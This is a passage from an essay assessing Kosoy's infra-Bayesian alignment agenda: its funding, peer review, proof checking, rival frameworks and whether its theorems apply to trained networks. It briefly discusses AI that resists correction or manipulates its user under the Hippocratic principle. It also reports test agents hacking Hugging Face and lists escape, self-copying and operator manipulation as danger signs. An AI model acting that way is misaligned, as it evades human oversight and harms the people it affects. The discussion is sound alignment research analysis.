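Habryka's difficulty was common. One reader who had given up on the original posts wondered whether an infradistribution was a Bayesian model of other Bayesian agents, and admitted still not knowing what the basic objects were. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, explains the older theory of credal sets, which its writer already knew, but describes infradistributions as a further generalisation that the writer did not yet fully understand.

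In his early 2021 introduction, Shimi suggested that a careful reader set aside between two hours and an afternoon, and warned that he was not sure he understood every proof. He said he had to consult many Wikipedia pages on measure theory and functional analysis to follow the general case. So he restricted the theory to finitely many outcomes, where a belief becomes a set of points in ordinary space and linear algebra is enough.

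How much a reader needs to know therefore depends on what they want to check. The urn example requires only fractions, and a commenter explained the main idea to the confused reader in a few paragraphs. Checking the general theorems takes far more preparation. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) starts with eight background textbooks, on subjects including computational complexity, functional analysis, probability and category theory. It then lists seven main texts on AI theory, a lecture and six papers on reinforcement learning, and two works on the foundations of agency, all before the material on infra-Bayesianism.

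Kosoy recommends only certain chapters of most of the books, and she had not read all of the books cover to cover herself. But even the selected chapters would take someone without a mathematics degree a year or more. People who already know the mathematics mostly work on other things and have little reason to spend months on a theory that few of their colleagues have heard of.

Kosoy has tried many ways of bringing people into the work. In March 2022 she advertised a job for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism, and in April she advertised another for a mathematician to work on the agenda. In September she announced a prize for contributions, with a fast track into research at ALTER. Video lectures followed in October 2024, and mentorship programmes in 2025 and 2026.

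Two groups use the name ALTER. One is the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli non-profit where Kosoy is director of AI research. The other is the ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project, which supports researchers working on the agenda and operates under another organisation's charitable status. CORAL, which Kosoy also leads, is separate from both.

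Other funders paid people to learn the theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on a very large scale, lists two such grants in *CLR Fund*. The table includes them alongside other efforts that have a known result or would be expected to have one.

| Date | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | £9,600 to Lukas Holter Melgaard for a three-month project summarising infra-Bayesianism | The funder names no write-up |
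| June 2022 | $70,000 to Gergely Szűcs for an overview of alignment research and a start on his own | He later wrote an article on physicalism and quantum mechanics |
| 2022–2023 | Places at MATS | Matolcsi's audit, and an attempt to repair infra-Bayesian logic that did not succeed |
| October 2023 | $9,000 to Paul Rapoport for independent research | A write-up, *Infra-bayesian Agents Play Population Games for Fabulous Prizes* |

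Rapoport's small grant may have had the largest effect, because he went on to mentor the thirteen SPAR participants who built the first working infra-Bayesian agents in 2026. The failed attempt to repair infra-Bayesian logic was also useful, because it showed others that several natural approaches don't work. In these cases at least, the people working on a research problem contributed more than the person whose task was to summarise.

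The best explanations came years after the original posts. Gelb's 2025 series starts from ordinary reinforcement learning and works through some of the original proofs in more detail. Gaps in an argument tend to show when someone else writes it out at greater length, so the series is a check on correctness as well as a textbook. Kosoy and Pathak also refer readers to a short introduction to imprecise beliefs that David Dalrymple published in July 2026.

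Independent judges are still hard to find. People who spend a year on the reading list usually do so to join the programme, often with Kosoy as mentor, and people who doubt the approach have little reason to put in the time. Over time, most qualified judges will therefore be people who found the agenda promising at the start. Matolcsi shows that such a person can still be a severe critic, but he is one case. The agenda would be better tested if a funder paid a few sceptical mathematicians to learn the material and assess it.

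### Peer review

This problem affects academic reviewers less, because the conferences choose them and they already know the mathematics. They began to see work from the agenda after Kosoy enrolled at the Technion in Haifa, where she is a doctoral student in the group of the learning theorist Shay Moran. She describes her doctoral research and her work for CORAL as the same thing. The agenda's learning theory is therefore now university research too, though most of the money still comes from grants.

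Three papers have passed peer review. Kosoy's study of imprecise bandits, which began as her master's thesis, became a 75-page article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Appel and Kosoy's general theory of robust decisions appeared the same year, filling 83 pages in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading venue in the field. Kosoy's paper on predicting sets of labels appeared at COLT in 2026, and she also presented it to mathematicians at the Technion that January.

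Reviewers of this kind are best placed to judge novelty. Someone who knows the literature on bandits can tell whether a bound improves on earlier ones, and is likely to notice a rediscovery like that of the 1993 update rule. This is also easier with the papers than with the forum posts, because the papers use the field's vocabulary and relate their results to its existing theories. Moran co-authored one of these theories, *partial concept classes*, in which a hypothesis may be undefined on some inputs. Kosoy and Pathak call it the most notable earlier work on partial descriptions of an environment, and the 2026 COLT paper uses one of its complexity measures.

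Peer review says less about correctness than people often assume. Appel and Kosoy explain all their results in roughly the first 13 pages, and most of the other 70 are proofs. Reviewers have a few weeks and several papers to read, so they can check the main ideas and the suspicious steps, but hardly every line. In a neighbouring subject, the 2016 work on reflective oracles appeared at a reviewed conference, but Wyeth and colleagues pointed out the gap in its solution to the grain of truth problem only nine years later.

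Reviewers do consider fit, but they judge it by the standards of learning theory. In the introduction to the label-prediction paper, Kosoy motivates the problem with the movements of a car whose driver is unpredictable, an app that suggests emojis, and the compression of files with an unknown syntax. She does not mention AI alignment there. A reviewer could find these examples convincing and recommend the paper without having any opinion about the agenda. Kosoy was interested in how a learner could build complex knowledge from simple parts, a much larger question than the one the conference had to assess.

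Kosoy and Pathak connect their work to alignment but call it only a small step. That seems right, and it describes all the reviewed papers, which cover bandits, short episodes and the prediction of labels. The bridge transform, the measure of agency and Physicalist Superimitation have stayed mostly on alignment forums, where anyone may comment but nobody has the job of checking the proofs. So peer review has been most thorough for the parts of the agenda furthest from a method for aligning an AI.

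### What a computer could check

Mathematicians can also write a proof in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. This used to be slow work for specialists, but AI models have now made it easy enough for a group as small as CORAL to consider for its main theorems. No infra-Bayesian result seems to have a computer-checked proof yet, but some results in neighbouring subjects do.

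Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019) used Lean to check a basic theorem of learning theory about a classifier that learns a single threshold from examples, such as the temperature above which a patient counts as feverish. The theorem limits how often the classifier is likely to be wrong after seeing a given number of examples. The proof looks simple on paper, but formalising it raised several subtleties. One was *measurability*, the kind of technical condition textbooks often skip, which an event must meet to have a well-defined probability.

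Infra-Bayesian proofs are probably more prone to problems of this type. Many concern sets of distributions over infinite histories, and they need the sets to be closed and minimums to exist. A mistake on either point could invalidate a theorem without affecting the examples people use to test their intuition, nearly all of which have finitely many outcomes.

The newest paper is another good candidate for a computer check of its proofs. Kosoy and Pathak say that AI models drafted the proofs in the appendices from notes that already contained the arguments, and that the two of them then revised the drafts over many rounds. The main text, which is largely their own writing, gives mostly proof sketches, so the full arguments for the √T bound and the hardness results are in the appendices. Kosoy and Pathak do not mention a computer check, which would assure readers that no error had entered the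 proofs between the notes and the final draft.

A checked proof would establish that a theorem is correct, provided that the formal statement matches the intended one, but not that the definitions are good. Lean would have accepted the theorems about the original bridge transform, for example.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean to verify John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. One of the axioms, *independence*, implies that an agent with no preference between a bet on black and a bet on yellow from Ellsberg's urn should be just as happy with an equal mixture of the two. An infra-Bayesian agent violates this axiom because it values the mixture more highly than either bet alone. Lean can confirm what follows from independence, but people will have to decide by other means whether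 a rational agent should obey it.

Making proofs easier to produce could still help indirectly with fit. A sceptic could write down a property that any sensible agent ought to have, and ask an AI model to prove or refute that a given definition provides it. For the original bridge transform, one such property is that the agent can have a reason to stop a program from running. A refutation would have exposed the monotonicity problem to someone who had never read the theory's proofs. The sceptic would first have to think of the right property, which depends more on good judgement about agents than on having read fifteen textbooks.

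Some parts of the agenda are not ready for formal proof checking. The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, for example, has no exact statement to give to a proof checker. Trying to formalise such parts would mainly show how much remains to be defined, which might be worth knowing.

### Two frameworks that began in words

Other alignment researchers started from claims in ordinary language and looked for ways to test them. Two of their frameworks had the same funder as Kosoy's work, which makes them easier to compare with it.

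The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by John Wentworth, holds that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, because most details of a system have no effect far away. For example, a few quantities such as temperature and pressure summarise nearly everything about a gas that matters to someone across the room. If the hypothesis is true, an AI's internal concepts should resemble ours closely enough for people to find and refer to them. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis.

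Outsiders can test a version of the hypothesis without Wentworth's help by training different networks and comparing their internal representations. Researchers with no connection to him have since reported that the representations of large vision and language models grow more alike as the models improve. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the hypothesis is loose. The networks might have similar representations only because they were trained on similar data by similar methods, and those representations might not contain the concepts that people care about.

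Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have meanwhile made the idea mathematical. They define a *natural latent* as a variable that meets two conditions: the parts of a system are independent once one knows the variable, and one can work out the variable even if some parts are missing. The bias of a coin is an example. Given the bias, 1,000 flips are independent, and any 500 of them reveal the bias to within a few percentage points. There are now theorems about when two agents' latents must correspond. So this framework has moved towards Kosoy's way of working, and its readers face the same question of whether the definition captures what they mean by a concept.

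*Shard theory*, developed by Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope, has moved in the other direction. It holds that reinforcement learning usually gives a system many separate drives, or shards, each active in certain situations, rather than one overall goal. Turner and colleagues looked for such drives in a small network that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven internal channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and could partly control where the network went by editing them.

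Anyone with a computer and some programming experience can repeat such an experiment in a few days. The work also led to a practical technique, the *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Steering vectors are now common in language model research, but people use them without believing in shard theory, and the technique's success is little evidence for the theory. Shard theory still has no agreed definition of a shard, so it is unclear what behaviour would count against it.

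Habryka evaluated Turner's work in the same report as Kosoy's second grant. Bergal and colleagues list $220,000, approved but not yet paid, for a year of Turner's research on shard theory and the internal workings of trained agents, and $115,411 for a team he had led on steering vectors. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with Turner's choice of directions, but he considered the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. The work had produced more insight than he expected, and he concluded that he had been at least partly wrong. He could judge Turner's work by reading the results, whereas he had to ask other people about Kosoy's agenda.

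Words and experiments may not be easier to judge than theorems. Before shard theory, Turner proved theorems about when an optimal agent tends to seek power over its environment. Habryka thought these were worth having but regretted their academic presentation, which had repeatedly led people to overestimate what they showed. According to Habryka, Turner came to regret it too.

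## Do the theorems bear on trained neural networks?

People could overestimate Kosoy's theorems in the same way, since none of the main ones is about a neural network. They concern ideal agents, bandits and short episodes, while companies build AI by adjusting billions of numbers until a network does well in training. Her case that the theorems matter anyway depends on four premises:

1. Experiments alone can't tell us how AI systems will behave at new scales or with new designs.
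2. If we don't understand some aspect of agency, an AI either lacks it and is too weak to protect us, or has it and is probably misaligned.
3. Highly capable systems will be close enough to the ideal agents of the theory for the theorems to tell us something about them.
4. Researchers can finish enough of the theory before dangerous AI arrives.

Matolcsi wrote a general review in 2023, after studying infra-Bayesianism for about three months. Roughly, he accepts that alignment needs some theory but doubts that this one describes real systems or will be ready in time.

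### Can experiments alone tell us enough?

Kosoy explained her view of experiments in an interview with Will Petillo, before her work on bandits came out in 2024. Experimenters measure a trend in today's systems and extend it, she argued, but the trend may break at an untested scale, or developers may switch to a different algorithm, and nobody can predict this without an explanation of the trend. Researchers usually correct such mistakes afterwards, which is impossible if the mistake kills everyone. She compared AI with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. If climatologists had only a correlation, people could argue forever about whether something else was causing the warming.

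Scaling laws are a counterexample. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites work showing that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, follows precise power laws. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage. Researchers found these laws by experiment and still have no agreed explanation.

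But loss is an average over data like the training data, and many functions can fit that data equally well yet disagree elsewhere. Matolcsi's agent that plays the wrong option for as long as its observations alternate is a small example, because it looks almost perfect in every ordinary bandit. So the premise is well supported for the question that matters most to alignment, which is how a system will behave in situations unlike its training.

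Kosoy goes further and finds it plausible that mathematics could answer all the questions without any new data, because algorithms are mathematical objects and physics is well understood. This is hard to accept for neural networks. She told Petillo that training a network can be intractable even on data the network could in principle fit perfectly. Networks succeed in practice because real data has some helpful structure that nobody has yet described, and people learned that this structure exists by training networks.

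She wants both theory and experiments, and thinks theory is the neglected one. She told Petillo that she planned to set up an experimental group to work closely with her, but had not got round to it. The 2026 simulations are a start, though they involve no neural networks.

### Must we understand an AI to align it?

Kosoy claims that an AI we don't understand is probably misaligned because human values are a tiny fraction of the values a mind could have. She told Petillo that human values such as love, friendship and beauty come from accidents of evolution on one planet. She also cited Nate Soares of MIRI, who argues that enough trial and error will eventually produce capable agents, as evolution did, because capable agents succeed at so many tasks, but that nothing similar pulls an agent towards human values.

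Petillo asked whether training on human writing might provide that pull. Kosoy agreed that it helps, but said that a complicated concept takes a lot of data to learn. An AI strong enough to defend people against other AIs would also have to make plans far beyond anything in its human examples, and its values might not carry over.

Another objection is that an AI need not be exactly right if people can correct it. Matolcsi distrusts any AI that works out his values and then maximises them. If an AI made a strange discovery about cosmology, he would want it to report the discovery and wait for instructions. Alignment researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it does not resist correction. In her short posts, Kosoy asks why a mistake that spoiled the AI's goals would not also spoil its corrigibility. She thinks the idea makes sense only if the designers specify which parts of the AI have to be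 right from the start.

She proposed one such specification, the *Hippocratic principle*, under which the AI should not make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had carried on alone. In her sketch, the user keeps reporting the chances of success and failure over time, and the AI learns how the user tends to act. The AI then acts for a short period, choosing among actions the user might have taken anyway and favouring those that lead to a more optimistic report.

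The danger is that the AI will improve the report by manipulating the user. But suppose the user correctly puts the chance of failing soon at 1%, counting manipulation as failure. Then the user's own behaviour leads to manipulation at most 1% of the time. An AI that picks the most promising of five samples of that behaviour can raise this to about 5%, while probably doing better than the user the rest of the time. Kosoy later decided the sketch was not quite right and revised it.

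Her reply is a good answer to people who treat corrigibility as a way to avoid hard thinking. But it also weakens her premise, because if designers can get a margin of error by making certain parts reliable, they need to understand only those parts and not every aspect of agency. That would still take theory, though perhaps much less than the agenda aims for.

### Will capable systems resemble the ideal?

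Matolcsi uses chess to explain the case for studying ideal agents. The perfect strategy, minimax, considers every possible continuation. No computer could run it, but one can easily prove that it never loses to scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate. One can then expect the same of Garry Kasparov or the chess program AlphaZero, because both approximate minimax. Reaching that conclusion by studying Kasparov's neurons would be far harder. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a more modest benefit by analogy with engineers, who think more clearly about engines if they know concepts such as heat and entropy, even when they calculate nothing.

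The example also shows how the approach can fail, since beginners often lose to scholar's mate. A theorem about minimax is a poor guide to how they play but a good guide to how grandmasters play, because grandmasters are closer to the ideal.

Matolcsi doubts that AI will be close enough to an ideal agent for the theorems to help when it first becomes dangerous. He guesses that the first AIs able to defeat humanity will have roughly the combined abilities of Napoleon and Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, and will be able to copy themselves in huge numbers. Napoleon had fairly consistent goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. But knowing the difference between a Bayesian and an infra-Bayesian would not have helped a British general predict his movements or a schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful. Matolcsi expects the first dangerous AIs to be collections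 of rough heuristics, as Napoleon was, but stranger. Kosoy guesses that even imperfect systems will be easier to understand as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents.

Kosoy has also sketched a theorem that could support the premise. Suppose an environment is so complex that no finite description captures it, yet some computable policy does as well as possible there in the long run. The policy must also be optimal in other environments, because otherwise "the environment in which this policy is optimal" would be a finite description of this one. It must therefore be optimal in infinitely many environments, which makes it a learning algorithm for all of them. The argument implies that any process that selects for success in a complex world, such as evolution or the training of a network, will tend to produce learning agents. A rigorous version would probably need a specific regret bound instead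 of the long-run limit.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a policy can count as a learner of infinitely many environments without learning anything. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward and the right lever never does, while a screen shows an endless string of digits that no program could produce. This environment is infinitely complex, yet always pulling the left lever is optimal. Each different string of digits makes a different environment, and the same policy is optimal in all of them. A useful theorem would have to show that the environments require different behaviour. Kosoy's open questions include how large the set of environments must be, what happens when computing power is limited, and whether the policy has to be an infra-Bayesian learner.

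Kosoy has also described how a network could become capable without being the kind of agent her theory is about. A human mind is much less complicated than the whole world, so with enough computing power, a learner's hypothesis class might include a good model of a person even though it could never include the world. By imitating people, the learner would pick up their ways of coping with a world they can't fully model. She thought that progress might stall for a while near human level, until someone supplied what was missing.

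Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so the models' progress is not a clean test of this idea. But to the extent that their abilities come from imitating human writing, infra-Bayesianism may describe the people who wrote the training data better than it describes the network.

Matolcsi also complained that the theory had many definitions and some conjectures, but hardly any proofs that infra-Bayesian agents had a desirable property that AIXI lacked. He attributed this to the difficulty of the problems and the team having only two people, and advised newcomers to try their own approach before studying Kosoy's. This part of his review is now out of date. There are regret bounds for robust bandits, and infra-Bayesian physicalism, which he considered a failure because of the monotonicity principle, has a proposed repair. His argument about Napoleon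 still applies, because none of the new results shows how close a trained network comes to the ideal.

Similar doubts apply to *agent foundations*, the wider field of research into what agents are. According to an annual survey of AI safety quoted in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), the field's strategy is to understand agents independently of what they are made of, work out what any aligned system must be like, and eventually design architectures that stay safe even when they reflect on themselves. One critic has said that the field's persistent failure to connect ideal models with real systems made him doubt that the models were relevant at all.

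### Does deep learning already use the missing prior?

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn with the rich but tractable simplicity prior that the agenda still lacks. She includes transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

Her reason is that deep learning works on text, sound and images, although learning is intractable for data in general. These kinds of data presumably share some simple property that makes them learnable. She told Petillo that it might be *compositionality*, meaning that the world consists of parts, and processes on different scales of space and time can often be treated separately. For example, if ten objects with ten states each don't affect one another, a learner can model each object separately, which takes 100 states in total instead of ten billion joint states.

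If Kosoy is right, a theory of deep learning would also be a theory of the missing prior, and theorems about agents with that prior could apply to trained networks. She described two other ways the agenda could be useful. It could lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning and come with guarantees, or it could provide simple models for designers of practical systems to imitate. Deep Q-learning, for example, adapts a simpler method that has a well-developed mathematical theory, using a network to estimate the value of each action. Designers might adapt a provably aligned toy algorithm in the same way.

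Matolcsi doubts the first two. He thinks that even an excellent theory of deep learning, like an excellent theory of the brain, would probably describe something very unlike an ideal agent. He also expects opaque training methods to produce transformative AI before anyone devises a transparent alternative. Imitating a simple model requires less of the theory but also provides less assurance. Deep Q-learning lacks the guarantees of the simpler method it is based on, and a system based on an aligned toy model might likewise not be aligned.

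Kosoy did not make deep learning theory a priority in 2023, because many academics were already working on it and a breakthrough might make AI much more capable. She thought alignment researchers could reasonably work on it if they were well placed to contribute and disciplined enough to keep dangerous results to themselves. She also wanted a theory general enough to cover both humans and algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

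Her group's work has since moved closer to trained neural networks. CORAL's appeal for a third researcher listed *compositional learning theory* first among its main areas of work. The goal is to explain how a learner can use compositionality to exponentially reduce the data and computation it needs. Kosoy wrote that this might explain why deep learning generalises as it does, or lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees. The worry about capabilities, which she had acknowledged might apply to other parts of the agenda, applies here too. Companies would want an algorithm that needed exponentially less data whether or not they cared about its guarantees, but she did not list this among the project's risks.

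The work has two main starting points, both languages for describing worlds. *Compositional polytope-MDPs* have one operation for combining parts that don't interact and another for arranging processes in a hierarchy of timescales. An agent can compute the best policy for such a world in time polynomial in the length of the world's description. *String machines* are more powerful and based on diagrams. Without restrictions they can express any program, which makes them as impractical as AIXI's hypotheses, so the task is to find the right restrictions. In 2023, regret bounds for the first language and learning algorithms for the second were still listed as future work.

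UK AISI mentions both languages in its call for research. It asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for the most advanced AI, so that alignment proofs apply to real systems. This would require a computable prior that favours simplicity, with planning and regret computable in polynomial time. The call is a sign of outside interest, from a government institute, in the agenda's central problem. But UK AISI lists the question among those on which it knows of no earlier work, so an answer is still far away.

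Most of the call concerns problems closer to current practice, where related mathematics might help sooner. For example, training a model while it is in use can keep its average regret low, but a single error may still be disastrous in medicine or AI research. UK AISI asks whether a model could decline unsafe or uncertain tasks and still have bounded regret, while its overseer learns as much as possible. It also wants a theory of systems that run code and consult other models as part of their reasoning. This resembles Kosoy's work on *metacognitive agents*, which can run programs internally and learn from the results. Neither question requires settling what an ideal agent is, so progress on them would be only weak evidence for the rest of the agenda.

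### Is there enough time?

In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. She thought progress had been good for the hours worked, but that most of the work remained. Soares had argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy replied that her agenda had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. The evidence for this is mixed so far, since others have contributed explanations, software and the repair to physicalism, but Kosoy or Appel is an author of every major paper on robust bandits.

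MIRI, one of Kosoy's funders, decided there was too little time to develop the theory and turned to influencing policy. Kosoy told Petillo that AI capable of causing human extinction was probably several decades away. She also argued that successful regulation would only provide more time, which someone would then have to use to develop theory. She has since said she supports campaigns to pause AI development. A long pause would make the fourth premise much more plausible, but it is not assured.

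An incident in July 2026 made an estimate of several decades harder to defend. AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kosoy told Petillo that unmistakable evidence of danger, such as AIs escaping confinement and hacking computers, would appear only when it was almost too late. Her list also included AIs copying themselves to other machines and manipulating their operators, so the incident matches only part of it, but by her standard it is still a reason to expect less time.

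The size of the gap between AI's performance on tidy tasks and on messy real-world work is disputed, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded before the hack, treats it as one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure the gap by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and shop, where the AIs have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If AI takes a long time to master such work, theorists have more time than AI's results in mathematics would suggest.

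AI can also speed up the theory itself. Kearns and Roth, both learning theorists, report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026) that AI tools can now write rigorous proofs from high-level sketches. GPT-6 Astra also improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound.

AI has been slower to help with concepts. The mathematician Aaron Pixton wrote in August 2026 that AI had begun to improve his understanding of mathematics that year, but only a little. *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* includes a reply from a colleague of David Lorell, who works on natural latents. The colleague found AI excellent for searching the literature and good for writing code, but almost always useless for new theory. He had not yet formed a view of the models that came out later in the year, and models have improved again since.

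This difference matters because many of the agenda's worst difficulties have been with definitions, from the original bridge transform to regret for physicalist agents. Making proofs instant would only double the pace of research if they take up half of a theorist's time, but would make it five times as fast if they take up 80%. AI is also speeding up AI development, so the theory gains time only if AI speeds up the theory more. That could happen for robust bandits, where the definitions are settled, but it seems less likely for the search for a prior.

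*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that an incomplete agenda could still be useful as a starting point for future AIs that do research. People would then rely less on the AIs' own judgement about what to work on. Kosoy's agenda suits this plan unusually well because she has divided it into dozens of numbered research directions, many of them precise. A reader objected that the need to hand the work over might reduce its value tenfold, and that the work takes time away from making current systems safer.

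The plan also assumes that people can trust the AI researchers' work. A proof checker would not catch a definition of the user that leaves somebody out, so people would still need to understand the theory well enough to judge its definitions.

Even a small chance of finishing in time could justify some of the work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing the probability of each timeline against how much good the work would do in it. If the agenda has a 10% chance of being ready in time, it is as good a bet as a project that is sure to be ready but would do a tenth as much good. This supports funding a few theorists but not relying on them.

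### What would count as evidence?

A prediction that later came true would be the best evidence that the agenda is relevant to trained networks. Researchers could construct artificial worlds from independent parts, use compositional learning theory to predict how much data a transformer needs as the number of parts grows, and then train the transformer to test the prediction. The prediction would have to be more accurate than one from a curve fitted to smaller experiments, since otherwise the theory would have added nothing to an ordinary scaling law.

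Testing infra-Bayesianism specifically is harder. Learning the even-bits rule would not be enough, since a Bayesian mixture can learn it too. Ellsberg's urn would distinguish the two theories better. Researchers could train agents from scratch on many urns whose mix of black and yellow balls changes unpredictably, and then offer them bets. Infra-Bayesian agents prefer an equal mixture of bets on black and yellow to either bet alone. If the agents consistently came to share this preference, although nobody had trained them to, this would suggest that training produces something like Knightian uncertainty. Language models would be poor subjects, because their training data includes descriptions of the urn.

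The dispute over Napoleon depends on whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. If more capable models pursue the same goals more consistently across unrelated situations, theorems about ideal agents should describe them better. If models that can do years of research on their own still have goals that change with the wording of a request, Matolcsi will have been right about the first systems that matter.

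The agenda would look less necessary if someone explained how deep learning generalises without using the agenda's concepts, and developers could use that explanation to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations. A long run of safe AI systems built by trial and error would also count against it, though less strongly. Kosoy could reply that the dangerous change happens at a larger scale, but that reply could excuse any amount of contrary evidence unless she said in advance roughly what scale she expects.

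Evidence about timing should come first. AI can now do much of the proving, so researchers should solve the agenda's well-defined problems quickly, beginning with an efficient learner for worlds where actions have consequences. If they do, and then find the prior and the definition of regret for physicalist agents, the fourth premise will look much stronger than it did in 2023. If theorems accumulate but the prior and the definition are still missing, a shortage of proofs was not the main obstacle.
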